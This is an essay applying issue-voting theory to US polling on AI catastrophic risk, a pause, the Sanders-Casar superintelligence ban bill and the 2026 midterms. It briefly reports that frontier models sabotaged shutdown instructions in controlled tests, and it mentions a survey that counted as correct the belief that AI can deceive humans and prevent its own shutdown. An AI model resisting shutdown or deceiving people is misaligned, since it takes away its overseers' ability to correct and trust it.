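# How AI Catastrophic Risk Could Become an Electoral Issue

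## What makes an issue decide votes

AI catastrophic risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because it acts against human wishes. Most Americans tell pollsters they want AI development slowed or tightly controlled, but that opinion doesn't necessarily affect who wins elections. Political scientists have studied the gap between opinions and votes since the 1950s, on subjects such as foreign aid, school integration and Vietnam. They call it issue voting when someone's vote does depend on a policy question.

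Definitions of catastrophe differ in how much harm they require. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) sets a fairly low threshold. It covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier models (the most capable AI systems) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage. A bad industrial accident could cause that much harm. Campaigners who talk about catastrophe usually mean something far larger, such as an engineered pandemic, or a superintelligence (AI that outperforms humans at nearly all intellectual tasks) that nobody can switch off.

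Voters also worry about more immediate effects of AI, including losing their jobs, electricity prices, and data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, being built near their homes and drawing on the same power grid. Parents worry about what chatbots tell their children. The International AI Safety Report sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. Biological weapons fall under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and labor market effects under systemic risks.

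Polls can hide these distinctions. A woman who is angry about her power bill and a man who fears human extinction may both tell a pollster that AI should slow down, but they want different things from a candidate. Cheaper electricity would satisfy the woman but not the man.

### Three conditions

Campbell, Converse and colleagues (1960), in *The American Voter*, a study built mainly on University of Michigan surveys of the 1952 and 1956 presidential elections, set out three conditions that a voter must meet before an issue can affect the vote:

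1. The voter knows of the issue and has some opinion on it.
2. The voter cares about it, at least a little.
3. The voter sees that one party stands closer to that opinion than the other does.

*Issue Salience and Party Choice* (RePass, 1971) recounts that, on each of the 16 issues in the Michigan study, only 18 to 36 percent of the public met three conditions: they held an opinion, had a view of what the government was doing and saw a difference between the parties. (*From Confusion to Confusion* (Margolis, 1977) counts four conditions because it treats awareness of government policy as a separate one.) Party loyalty explained the most about how people voted, followed by the candidates' personal appeal and then issues.

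Some of the opinions people gave were hardly real. Philip Converse, one of the book's four authors, compared the answers that the same people gave in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On whether the government should leave things like electric power and housing to private business, he calculated that about half of the sample had answered at random and another 30 percent had offered no opinion, which leaves roughly one person in five with a real view. A poll that asks people whether they agree with a statement about AI may also collect random answers, especially from people who had never thought about the statement before the interview.

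RePass thought the Michigan researchers' gloomy result was partly due to their having chosen the issues themselves. In 1960 and 1964 their interviewers had also asked people to name the most important problems in their own words, and he worked from those answers. The third condition then looked much easier to meet. By Margolis's reading of the figures, 60 percent saw a difference between the parties on the issue they had named. Margolis still concluded that the average voter was as confused as ever about how to turn a preference into a vote.

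The groups were small, whichever side of that quarrel is right. In 1964, the year of the Civil Rights Act, racial problems made up 21 percent of the answers, and no other subject passed 7 percent. RePass suggested calling these groups issue publics, a term borrowed from Converse. An issue public is a minority who care strongly about one issue and may act on it, while a much larger number would merely agree if asked.

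The minority differs from the rest in salience, the weight a voter gives an issue when choosing how to vote. A person can hold an extreme view on an issue and give it no weight, so researchers need separate questions to measure salience and opinion.

Meier and Campbell (1979), in *Issue Voting*, offer a way to put the pieces together. (This is James Campbell, no relation to the Michigan book.) They interviewed registered voters around Syracuse, New York, three times during the 1972 contest between Richard Nixon and George McGovern. For each issue they scored how good or bad a voter thought a policy was, and how likely the voter thought each candidate was to favor it. They multiplied the two scores for each candidate, added up the products across issues, and subtracted one candidate's total from the other's. They recorded salience separately. If it goes into the product as a weight, the three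 conditions fit on one line, here for a single issue:

pull toward candidate A = w × p × (A − B)

Here *p* is the voter's opinion of the policy, from negative to positive with zero for no opinion, and *w* is the salience of the issue. *A* and *B* are how likely the voter thinks each candidate is to favor the policy. The product is zero if any factor is zero, so even passionate support for a policy has no effect on the vote if the voter thinks both candidates are equally likely to favor it.

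In a hypothetical town of 1,000 voters, 800 want the public swimming pool to open on Sundays and 200 don't. One candidate for mayor promises to open it and her rival opposes the change. Most of the 800 don't care enough about Sunday swimming to choose a mayor over it, and only 40 of them change their vote because of it. The 200 opponents include everyone who lives beside the pool's parking lot, and 60 of them change their vote, so the promise gains her 40 votes and loses her 60. The policy fails the second condition because its *p* is high but its *w* is very low.

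If the whole town cares a great deal about Sunday opening, the rival can see that in the polls and promise it too. *A* minus *B* then falls to zero, and the 800 go back to choosing on taxes or on which candidate they like. The issue fails the third condition and no longer decides votes, even though the swimmers may still get the Sunday opening they wanted.

Earlier researchers found that voters could not tell the parties apart and blamed the voters. Meier and Campbell emphasize that candidates have often avoided an issue, changed their stand or kept it vague, which leaves voters no definite position to perceive accurately. The first of their six conditions for issue voting is therefore the one voters cannot control, that the candidates take different positions.

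Their last condition is that voters' opinions on the issue must affect their choice of candidate. A voter may instead choose a candidate for other reasons and then adopt the candidate's opinions, so that her views match her vote even though the issue did not decide it. A single poll cannot show which came first, so they interviewed the same people repeatedly.

### Position issues and valence issues

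Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, distinguished two kinds of issue. On position issues, such as abortion law, voters want different things. On valence issues, such as low crime, nearly all voters want the same thing and judge who would deliver it. Stokes drew this distinction while criticizing a popular theory, formalized by the economist Anthony Downs, that places voters and parties along a line from left to right and has each party move to where the votes are. The theory suits position issues but not valence issues, because parties have no reason to move when nearly all voters are already at the same end of the line.

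Under Stokes's definition, an issue is a position issue if people want opposite outcomes, whether or not high principle is involved. He remarks in a note that earlier scholars had grouped the prohibition of alcohol with issues of style or ideals, but he would call it a position issue because some people wanted the ban and others wanted to be able to drink.

The 1972 campaign had both kinds of issue. Meier and Campbell tracked 11 issues through television news and campaign advertisements, and found six position issues on which Nixon and McGovern took different stands: military spending, amnesty, taxes, school busing, government-guaranteed jobs and Vietnam. The other five included law and order and political corruption, on which everyone wants the same outcome. Meier and Campbell kept such issues in their analysis because a voter can still rationally choose on them. For these issues, the *A*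 and *B* in the formula have to represent instead how much the voter trusts each candidate to bring about that outcome.

"Prevent an AI disaster" is a valence issue in this sense, because no politician campaigns for a disaster. "Pause AI" is a position issue. A pause is a halt, usually temporary and conditional, to the development of more powerful AI systems, and people who dread a catastrophe can still oppose one. They may expect AI to cure diseases, believe that China would carry on regardless, or hold jobs that depend on the industry. Even if 80 percent favor a pause and 20 percent oppose it, it is still a position issue, and the example of the pool's neighbors shows that a minority of that size can have a lot of influence.

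In California, politicians have agreed on the goal of preventing an AI catastrophe while disagreeing about the means. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an AI safety bill, SB-1047, in 2024 without appearing to oppose that goal. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, he then convened experts who recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the legislature turned their advice into the 2025 act with the 50-person threshold.

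Promising to keep AI safe offends nobody, but a rival can make the same promise, and voters can then only fall back on which party they already trust with the subject. Political scientists call a lasting reputation like this issue ownership. A candidate who promises a pause offers voters a visible difference, but also gives opponents of a pause a reason to vote against her. Magyar, Wagner and Zur argue in *Party strategies* that the valence and position models, which scholars had treated as competitors, complement each other. That seems right here, since a candidate might take a position on a pause largely as evidence on a valence issue, to convince voters that she takes the danger seriously.

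### What US elections do to a new issue

Americans elect the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate every two years. One of these elections held halfway through a president's four-year term is called a midterm, and the most recent was on 3 November 2026. The president is not on the ballot, but many voters treat the election as a verdict on him.

Before the general election, voters choose each party's candidate in a primary, where turnout is far lower. In a district that one party always wins, that party's primary effectively decides who takes the seat.

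Some election money goes through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. A company or a few rich donors can therefore pay for as much advertising for or against a candidate as they like.

Each House seat goes to one winner, in most states whoever gets the most votes, so two large parties win nearly all the seats. Many political scientists of the 1960s thought this pushed both parties toward vagueness, because a clear stand loses the voters who disagree with it and a party that needs half the country cannot lose many. Blakemore (1975), in *Issue Conflict among Party Followers*, collects their arguments, including Richard Scammon and Ben Wattenberg's 1970 advice to both parties to move to the center. On a scale of 100, they wrote, a candidate at 25 loses every vote from 26 up. That is strictly true only if the opponent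 stands at 26, but an opponent at 50 would still win most of the votes, those above about 38.

Blakemore doubted that the parties' supporters were so alike. In 1973 he asked 100 voters in Harrisonburg, Virginia, about 24 issues, and found Democrats and Republicans much further apart than a national survey had found them in 1958. A sample of 100 people in one town is weak evidence, but American politics has since moved in the direction he suspected, and the parties now clearly differ on abortion and immigration. The older argument still applies to issues on which the parties have not yet taken sides, where each party has a reason to say something reassuring and wait.

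Most European countries use some form of proportional representation, in which a party's share of the seats roughly follows its share of the votes, often once it passes a minimum such as Germany's 5 percent. A party with 8 percent of the vote gets about 8 percent of the seats, and may join the government if a larger party needs a partner. It can therefore survive on its issue public alone. In the United States, a party with 8 percent spread evenly across the country would win no seats.

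An American issue public has to work inside the two large parties, and it has the most influence in primaries. If 3,000 people in a district vote only on AI risk, they make up 1 percent of the electorate in a November election with 300,000 voters. In a primary where 40,000 people divide among three candidates, 3,000 votes can easily be the difference between first and second place.

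## What voters say about AI danger and a pause

In late September 2026, AP-NORC, a polling center run by the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Only 8 percent called it too slow, while 64 percent called it too fast and about a quarter thought it was right (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

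Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast might want a safety law, a one-year halt or a permanent ban. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. Yet in other polls, about two-thirds favor a pause, and a similar share backed a proposal in Congress that goes a good deal further. These results conflict less than they seem to because the pollsters asked quite different questions.

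### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. They unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, PBS News reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), no prominent American politician had called for an outright ban before. Congress has not passed the bill.

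According to the announcement, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would:

- permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying superintelligent AI;
- pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator is running and has set rules and a process for reviewing models;
- make that regulator a cabinet-level agency, which would monitor frontier systems, supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence;
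- punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and companies with the "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution;
- commit the United States to seek international agreements, and to use tools such as export controls, so that nobody builds superintelligence abroad either.

The ban covers more than its name suggests, because it includes systems with dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands, as well as systems that surpass human intelligence. An AI could subvert shutdown commands without being smarter than people at most things. Researchers have already documented frontier models sabotaging shutdown instructions in controlled tests, according to AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), so on a strict reading the ban might cover some existing AI.

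On 9 September, two weeks before the bill was ready, the polling firm Data for Progress released a survey of more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported that 68 percent supported it, including majorities of both parties' voters, and 25 percent opposed it. As Common Dreams describes it, the question combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so respondents could not support one and oppose the other. The survey is also not evidence that voters want 20-year prison sentences for AI developers.

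### Who asked and who paid

An organization that wants strict AI rules has a motive to ask questions that bring out support for them. The AI Policy Institute designed and ran its own survey, and its *New Polling* (2026) states that the institute aims to persuade policymakers and the public that AI urgently needs oversight because superintelligence could be catastrophic. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, interviewed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against building superintelligence, and published the results as *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). A year later the firm ran a shorter survey under its own name, which Mousicos (2026) described in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*. Data for Progress is a progressive organization, and Common Dreams names no outside client for the Data for Progress poll.

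Other poll sponsors have less at stake. Verasight, a survey company, funded *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) itself. AP-NORC, CBS News and Quinnipiac University poll on current news topics. Quinnipiac published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

| Pollster | Dates and sample | Who paid | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026; 2,140 adults | AP and NORC | Is AI in the US developing too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |
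| CBS News | Published 18 September 2026; Americans nationwide | CBS News | The pace of AI development | Slow it, but don't stop it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September 2026; US adults | Quinnipiac University | Which of four options for US AI companies comes closest to your view? | 47% slow down; 30% stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated |
| Verasight | 30 July–4 August 2025; 1,509 adults | Verasight | "Some experts" propose a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations are in place. Support or oppose? | 67% favor, 16% oppose, 17% not sure |
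| Bryson Gillette | 29 September–5 October 2025; 2,000 adults | Future of Life Institute | Support or oppose an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds support |
| Data for Progress, in Common Dreams | Published 9 September 2026; over 1,300 likely voters | Data for Progress | Support or oppose the Sanders-Casar pause and ban? | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | Late September 2026, published in October; 1,000 registered voters | Bryson Gillette | Should companies build AI smarter than humans at nearly everything? | 58% opposed |
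| AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026; 1,007 likely voters | AI Policy Institute | Ban AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or have no regulation? | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Same survey | AI Policy Institute | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards? | 21% ban, 66% standards |

The three polls with a plain yes-or-no question about a pause had results within a few points of one another, although their sponsors were a group that campaigns on AI, a progressive pollster and a survey company with no AI cause. The sponsors therefore do not seem to have affected the results much, though they may have influenced which questions voters were asked.

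### What the policy is up against

The last two rows of the table show results for the same ban, from the same sample over the same two days. The ban won by 46 points against no regulation and lost by 45 points against mandatory safety standards. The AI Policy Institute itself interprets the first result more as a rejection of having no rules than as a call for prohibition, which is the natural reading.

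The institute set out to test this by asking about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight ways. Support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. It was highest when respondents chose between mandatory standards and a policy that placed all responsibility for illegal activity on the users of AI, which only 8 percent chose. It was lowest when they were asked whether they supported government national-security testing of the most capable models, with no alternative offered; 23 percent opposed it. With 1,007 respondents, the margin of error is about four points either way, so chance alone doesn't explain the 19-point spread.

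Support depended more on what a question proposed than on its format. For example, 65 percent backed a formal review process for new models when they could support or oppose it, and 68 percent did when they had to choose between a review like the one for new drugs and a lighter approach.

In one experiment, the institute offered voters an identically worded ban on local data centers against two different alternatives. The ban won 57 percent support when the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, but 38 percent when the alternative was data centers with safety, security and job protections.

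Quinnipiac's result fits this pattern. Given four options, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent wanted them only to slow down. So a pause gets about two-thirds of the public in a yes-or-no question, but between a fifth and a third when a milder kind of caution is also offered. An election looks more like the second case, because a candidate who promises a pause may well face a rival who promises strong safety standards. On these figures, the rival would be closer to what most people who say yes to a pause want.

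### Agreeing with the interviewer

Some survey respondents agree with almost any statement, out of politeness or because agreeing takes less effort than thinking it through. Researchers call this acquiescence bias.

Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 want to ban a product, 20 want to allow it and 20 agree with whatever they hear. If an interviewer reads "the government should ban this product", 80 people agree. If she reads "the government should allow this product" to a similar group, 40 agree, twice as many as want that. A pollster can catch the problem by giving half the sample the statement and the other half its opposite. Or she can make people choose between the two policies. The 20 agreeable people will then probably split evenly, and the ban will get about 70.

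The highest numbers in AI polling come from statements like these. The AI Policy Institute asked voters to agree or disagree with three of them:

- the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch (86 percent agreed);
- the risk of losing control of AI is serious and Congress should ensure that someone addresses it (84 percent);
- companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control of it (82 percent).

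All three statements favor more control, so people who tend to agree with any statement raise the total each time. The third is also close to the ban in the table. Both would halt the most advanced work until someone shows that it is safe, though the ban would start sooner, with anything more powerful than today's systems. Roughly the same idea therefore got 82 percent when people were asked whether they agreed with it, 63 percent when it was set against no regulation, and 21 percent when it was set against mandatory standards.

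Acquiescence can't account for the whole difference. The question also mentions no downside to an off switch, and it is hard to imagine anyone arguing against one. But a campaigner who quotes the 82 percent as support for a halt is using the highest of three available numbers.

The survey firm Ipsos got a similar result in March 2026, which the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) includes in a memo on AI polling. Sixty-six percent of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down, and 76 percent felt that people need to keep up with its advancement. A politician could quote either figure, but the two views are compatible, and at least 42 percent of the sample must have held both if everyone answered both questions.

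### The pull of "until"

Most of the popular proposals contain the word "until", so voters can support the same pause while disagreeing about how long it would last. A voter who thinks companies will need six months to show that their systems are safe can support a pause until they do, and so can a voter who thinks they never will.

In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 30 percent of adults thought that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Another 34 percent would allow it only after someone has confirmed that it can be controlled and made safe. About half of the 64 percent who resisted superhuman AI did so conditionally.

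A ban with no such condition does much worse against unregulated development. The Searchlight Institute, a Democratic think tank, asked Americans about banning further AI research, according to a news story in The Greek Courier (2026). Regulation beat the ban by 62 percent to 18, much like the AI Policy Institute's result. But the ban lost to unregulated development by 34 percent to 30, with more than a third of respondents choosing neither, while the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban had won by 63 to 17. The word "until" can't account for all of that gap, because a ban on research also sounds broader than a ban on systems beyond today's.

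The conditions also vary in strictness. Verasight's was "until stronger regulations are in place", which Congress could meet with a single law even if nobody had learned how to control the systems. Quinnipiac's was that someone can evaluate the systems' safety. The Future of Life Institute's was proof of safety, which some researchers doubt anyone could supply. Most respondents have probably never thought about these differences, and the polls didn't prompt them to.

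### When slowing down has a price

Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would have downsides, so several pollsters have included a downside in their questions, usually slower development. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent favored making companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, while 9 percent were opposed. In a Gallup survey reported by Vigers and Lall in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 80 percent would keep rules for safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 percent would rather go as fast as possible. Harris found that 77 percent wanted companies to get AI right the first time even if that delayed breakthroughs, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

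Voters who already think AI is moving too fast would hardly see slower development as a drawback, so the prospect of losing to China is a better test of support for caution. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach and rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, 8 in 10 chose the careful approach. In September 2026, Reuters and Ipsos asked whether safe and responsible development or a lead over other countries mattered more, and respondents chose safety by 73 percent to 23, according to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026). In the Searchlight poll, about two-thirds wanted regulation for safety and privacy even if it slowed American AI compared with China's.

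The lowest figure came from a question that offered innovation as a reason for light regulation. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 percent favored strict regulation because of AI's potential risks and 25 percent favored minimal regulation to promote innovation.

Majority support for caution therefore holds up against the usual objections. But these questions were all about rules, or care in general, and none offered a choice between pausing AI in the United States and letting China carry on. Many voters would find that choice uncomfortable. In the Gallup survey, 80 percent wanted to keep the safety rules, but 79 percent also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported for the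 Associated Press that President Trump has opposed a slowdown on these grounds, and that slightly fewer than half of adults thought it highly important for the government to prioritize competing with China.

### Extinction, misuse and jobs

Some people who think AI is moving too fast are worried about something other than catastrophe. A Minnesota truck driver told the Associated Press, for its story on the AP-NORC poll, that his first concern was losing his job to driverless trucks on Interstate 35.

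At least two polls asked directly about extinction in September 2026, the month several AI researchers warned publicly that the technology could kill everyone. Quinnipiac found 73 percent of adults concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38 percent very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned. In a Politico poll, about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, according to Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). The title of Landymore's (2026) article on the Politico poll, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, overstates the result, because a person can see a moderate risk of disaster without being terrified.

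Most people also worry about losing control of AI when pollsters ask about it. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. In Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey, 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over a superintelligence.

Americans worry more about people using AI to do harm than about AI doing harm on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. A year earlier, 63 percent of respondents to an online survey believed that people could use AI in dangerous ways in the next few years. The advocacy group Demand Progress published that survey as Bullfinch Group's *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025). The question's examples ranged from blackmailing users to developing biological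 or nuclear weapons, so the 63 percent includes people with nothing worse than blackmail in mind.

Job loss gets similar or slightly higher numbers, and voters regard it as much more certain. Nearly 8 in 10 adults believe AI will reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, and only 6 percent expect it to add any, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor. These answers are forecasts, whereas the Quinnipiac figure of 73 percent measures concern about something that could happen, and a person may be somewhat concerned about an event she thinks very unlikely.

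When people rate each worry separately, they rate losing control of AI and harm to workers almost equally. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. In Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, 64 percent called AI systems pursuing their own goals in harmful ways a good reason not to build expert-level AI, and 61 percent said so of mass unemployment. When voters have to rank their worries, they put the pace of AI well behind household concerns. Third Way, a center-left think tank, gave 1,000 registered voters a long list in July 2026. Online predators came first, followed closely by the cost of living and scams against the elderly, while the pace of AI development landed in the bottom half (Whittaker 2026, *Proceed with Caution*).

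### How firm the opinions are

Philip Converse found that many survey answers are close to random, which is a reason to check how many people say they have no opinion. That number depends largely on whether the pollster lets them say so. In March 2026 Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people online about the pace of AI, and 57 percent called it too fast, 26 percent right and 2 percent too slow, while 15 percent were not sure. Half a year later, 64 percent said too fast in the AP-NORC poll, but opinion may not have changed at all, because almost everyone in that poll picked a side. If the unsure are left out of the Blue Rose poll, 67 percent of the remainder said too fast. Gold (2026), in *The public wants a say in AI development*, reported a September poll of voters in which only half said too fast.

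In Verasight's poll, 36 percent of respondents strongly favored a pause, 5 percent strongly opposed one, and 17 percent were not sure. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether slowing AI development would be good or bad, 55 percent said good, 13 percent said bad, and nearly a third chose neither.

The answers are not random, because they vary with people's other beliefs. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analyzed a national survey from 2023 and found that people who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support both slowing it and banning advanced forms of it. So were people who trusted the government, while those who trusted AI companies were less supportive.

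Support for slowing AI has also been steady for years, even as AI has become much more capable. In a 2023 poll in Public Citizen's memo, 72 percent of voters preferred to slow AI development. Support was between 66 and 68 percent in polls by Verasight in 2025 and by Ipsos and Data for Progress in 2026, though the questions have varied too much to establish a proper trend.

The public's mood has changed more than its policy preference. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55 percent, as Bloomberg reported in *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). It was 53 percent in September, so a month of alarming news about rogue AI agents does not seem to have raised it. Rutgers found that the share angry about AI grew from 19 percent in late 2024 to 30 percent in August 2026.

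Meanwhile, the share of Americans who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 percent in the year to March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In Third Way's survey, 55 percent of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 31 percent of all voters, but only 3 percent of daily users thought it needed no regulation.

Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey tested arguments on both sides most thoroughly. Respondents read a description of superhuman AI and then rated reasons for and against building it. Sixty-seven percent thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to build it, and 59 percent thought competing with other countries was. Sixty-six percent thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to. If the same people rated every reason, at least 33 percent accepted both the scientific argument for building it and the extinction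 argument against. A campaign could persuade these voters of either side, depending on which argument they hear more often.

The extinction argument persuaded 79 percent of the people who scored highest on a test of what AI can already do, and 48 percent of those who scored lowest. The test favored people who were already worried, because it counted as correct the belief that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. The gap is therefore weak evidence that voters will worry more as they learn more. People who called themselves advanced or expert in AI were less worried than most, and 46 percent of them supported unrestricted development.

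## How much the issue weighs in the vote

In an October 2026 NBC News poll, 3 percent of voters called AI data centers the most important issue facing the country. In the exit poll on election day, 56 percent said AI data centers had been a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that commenters on X used the NBC figure to argue that this was no "data center election". The magazine used the exit poll to argue that it was. Both figures can be right, because an issue can be a major factor in someone's vote without being the one they consider most important.

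### Ways to measure salience

The oldest method is the open question that RePass relied on, which asks people to name the country's most important problem. Respondents aren't given a list, so they have to already have an issue in mind to name it. Pew Research Center (2026) used a variant in July, asking voters which one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Pollsters then have to sort the answers into categories, as The Economist/YouGov (2026) did with registered voters' answers in October. A coder might put "robots could kill us" and "the data center is using our water" in the same category.

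Christopher Wlezien argued in *On the Salience of Political Issues* (2005) that the "most important problem" survey question doesn't separate how important an issue is to people from how much trouble it is causing at the moment. A voter may care a great deal about national defense but not name it because she thinks the country is well defended. If a war goes badly, she will name it, although her priorities haven't changed.

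Polls that ask voters to name the most important issue understate concern about AI catastrophe more than concern about most issues, because no such catastrophe has happened. Someone who believes that losing control of AI would be the worst event in history may still answer "groceries" because groceries are expensive today. A low share of answers is therefore weak evidence that voters think the danger is trivial, and somewhat better evidence that they won't base their vote on it this year.

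Pollsters can also ask people to choose from a list of issues. This is quick and the answers are easy to count, but the result depends on the list. The 15 issues offered in Echelon Insights' *December 2025 Omnibus Topline* (2025) did not include AI. Respondents who cared most about AI had to choose the nearest item or say "something else", which 2 percent of all respondents did.

An issue's rank also depends on how finely the pollster divides the subjects. Political Wire's *Corruption Is Now the Top Voter Issue* (2026) reports a CNBC survey of 1,000 registered voters in which corruption narrowly beat the cost of food and groceries. But the price of gas was a separate item, and a single item for living costs would probably have ranked first.

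| Issue | Pew Research Center, July 2026: one issue, in the voter's own words | Echelon Insights, December 2025: first choice from a list | CNBC in Political Wire, October 2026: one of the most important issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living costs | 15% | 26% | Groceries 34%, gas 23% |
| Corruption | 9% (ethics and reform) | 14% | 36% |
| Immigration | 7% | 10% | Not in the top four |
| Healthcare | 5% | 8% | Not in the top four |
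| Protecting democracy | Below 4% | 10% | 23% |
| AI | Below 4% | Not on the list | Not in the top four |

When a poll lets people choose only one top issue, an issue's share can fall without anyone caring less about it. Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm, found that the share naming inflation rose 7 points between March and May 2026, to 26 percent, while the share naming threats to democracy fell from 19 to 15 percent. Some people who stopped naming democracy were probably just as worried about it as before, but found prices more urgent. The share naming AI could fall the same way in a month when gas gets expensive.

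A third method is to ask people about each issue separately, and whether it matters to their vote. A majority can then say yes to several issues at once. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) describes a Pew survey in which 84 percent of registered voters called the economy very important to their midterm vote, and clear majorities in both parties said the same of the future of democracy. The exit poll's question about data centers was also of this type.

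Finally, researchers can estimate what matters to people from their choices instead of asking them. They can use a large survey to calculate how much the vote varies with opinion on one issue among people who share a party and agree on everything else. This method has the same problem that Meier and Campbell faced, because some voters copy their opinions from the candidate they already like.

A conjoint experiment avoids this problem by using invented candidates. Each respondent sees two profiles that list, say, a party, an age, a tax policy and a position on AI, and picks one. A computer sets every feature at random across thousands of pairs. If candidates who promise a pause win 53 percent of their contests and candidates who oppose one win 47, promising a pause rather than opposing it gains a candidate about six votes in every hundred. That figure reflects both what people want and how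 much they care, so it can be negative for a policy that most people favor. But respondents read the AI position right beside the party label, whereas many real voters would never learn what their candidates think about AI, so the estimate will probably be too high for an obscure issue.

### How 3 percent and 56 percent can both be true

Voters can call data centers a major factor in their vote even when the issue did not change it. For example, a hypothetical nurse in Ohio has seen her electricity bill go up, and her county is considering a data center. She tells NBC's interviewer that the cost of living is the most important issue facing the country. On election day, an exit pollster asks whether data centers were a factor in her vote, and she says they were a major one because she opposes the one in her county. She has voted for the Democrat in every election since 2008, including this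 one. She is counted in the exit poll's 56 percent but not in NBC's 3 percent.

If the two samples were alike, at least 53 of those 56 points came from people who would have named a different top issue, though many might have named a closely related one. Reason points out that voters' main worry about data centers is electricity prices, and that the largest group in the NBC poll chose the cost of living. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* calls data centers a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future, including anger at tech billionaires. A voter with any of these grievances could honestly call data centers a major factor.

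Calling an issue a factor in a vote doesn't show which way the vote went. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a data center in their community backed Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

Other surveys of people who had voted suggest that few based their vote on AI. Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said in a webinar that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 percent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026), which drew on interviews with 3,000 midterm voters, put inflation and the cost of living first. Healthcare, corruption, immigration and the war with Iran also mattered, but AI was not among its main findings.

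Yet Cygnal's respondents also put AI companies and data centers among the industries Democrats should crack down on, alongside health insurers and drug companies. Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. A ballot measure covers a single subject, so even a mild preference is enough to decide a person's vote. In a race between two candidates, voters weigh that preference against party, prices and everything else.

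For estimating votes, 3 percent is a much better starting point than 56 percent, but it could be too high or too low. Some people who name data centers as their top issue will vote for their usual party regardless. Other people rank the issue second and might base their vote on it if they see no difference between the candidates on their first concern. In the Echelon poll, including second choices raised the share choosing the cost of living from 26 to 44 percent.

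### No separate figure for catastrophe

None of these polls measured how many people based their vote on catastrophic risk. NBC and the exit poll asked about AI data centers, and Cygnal reported a single figure for AI. Voters who feared that a superintelligence would escape human control had no obvious answer, and might have chosen data centers as the closest option or an unrelated issue such as corruption.

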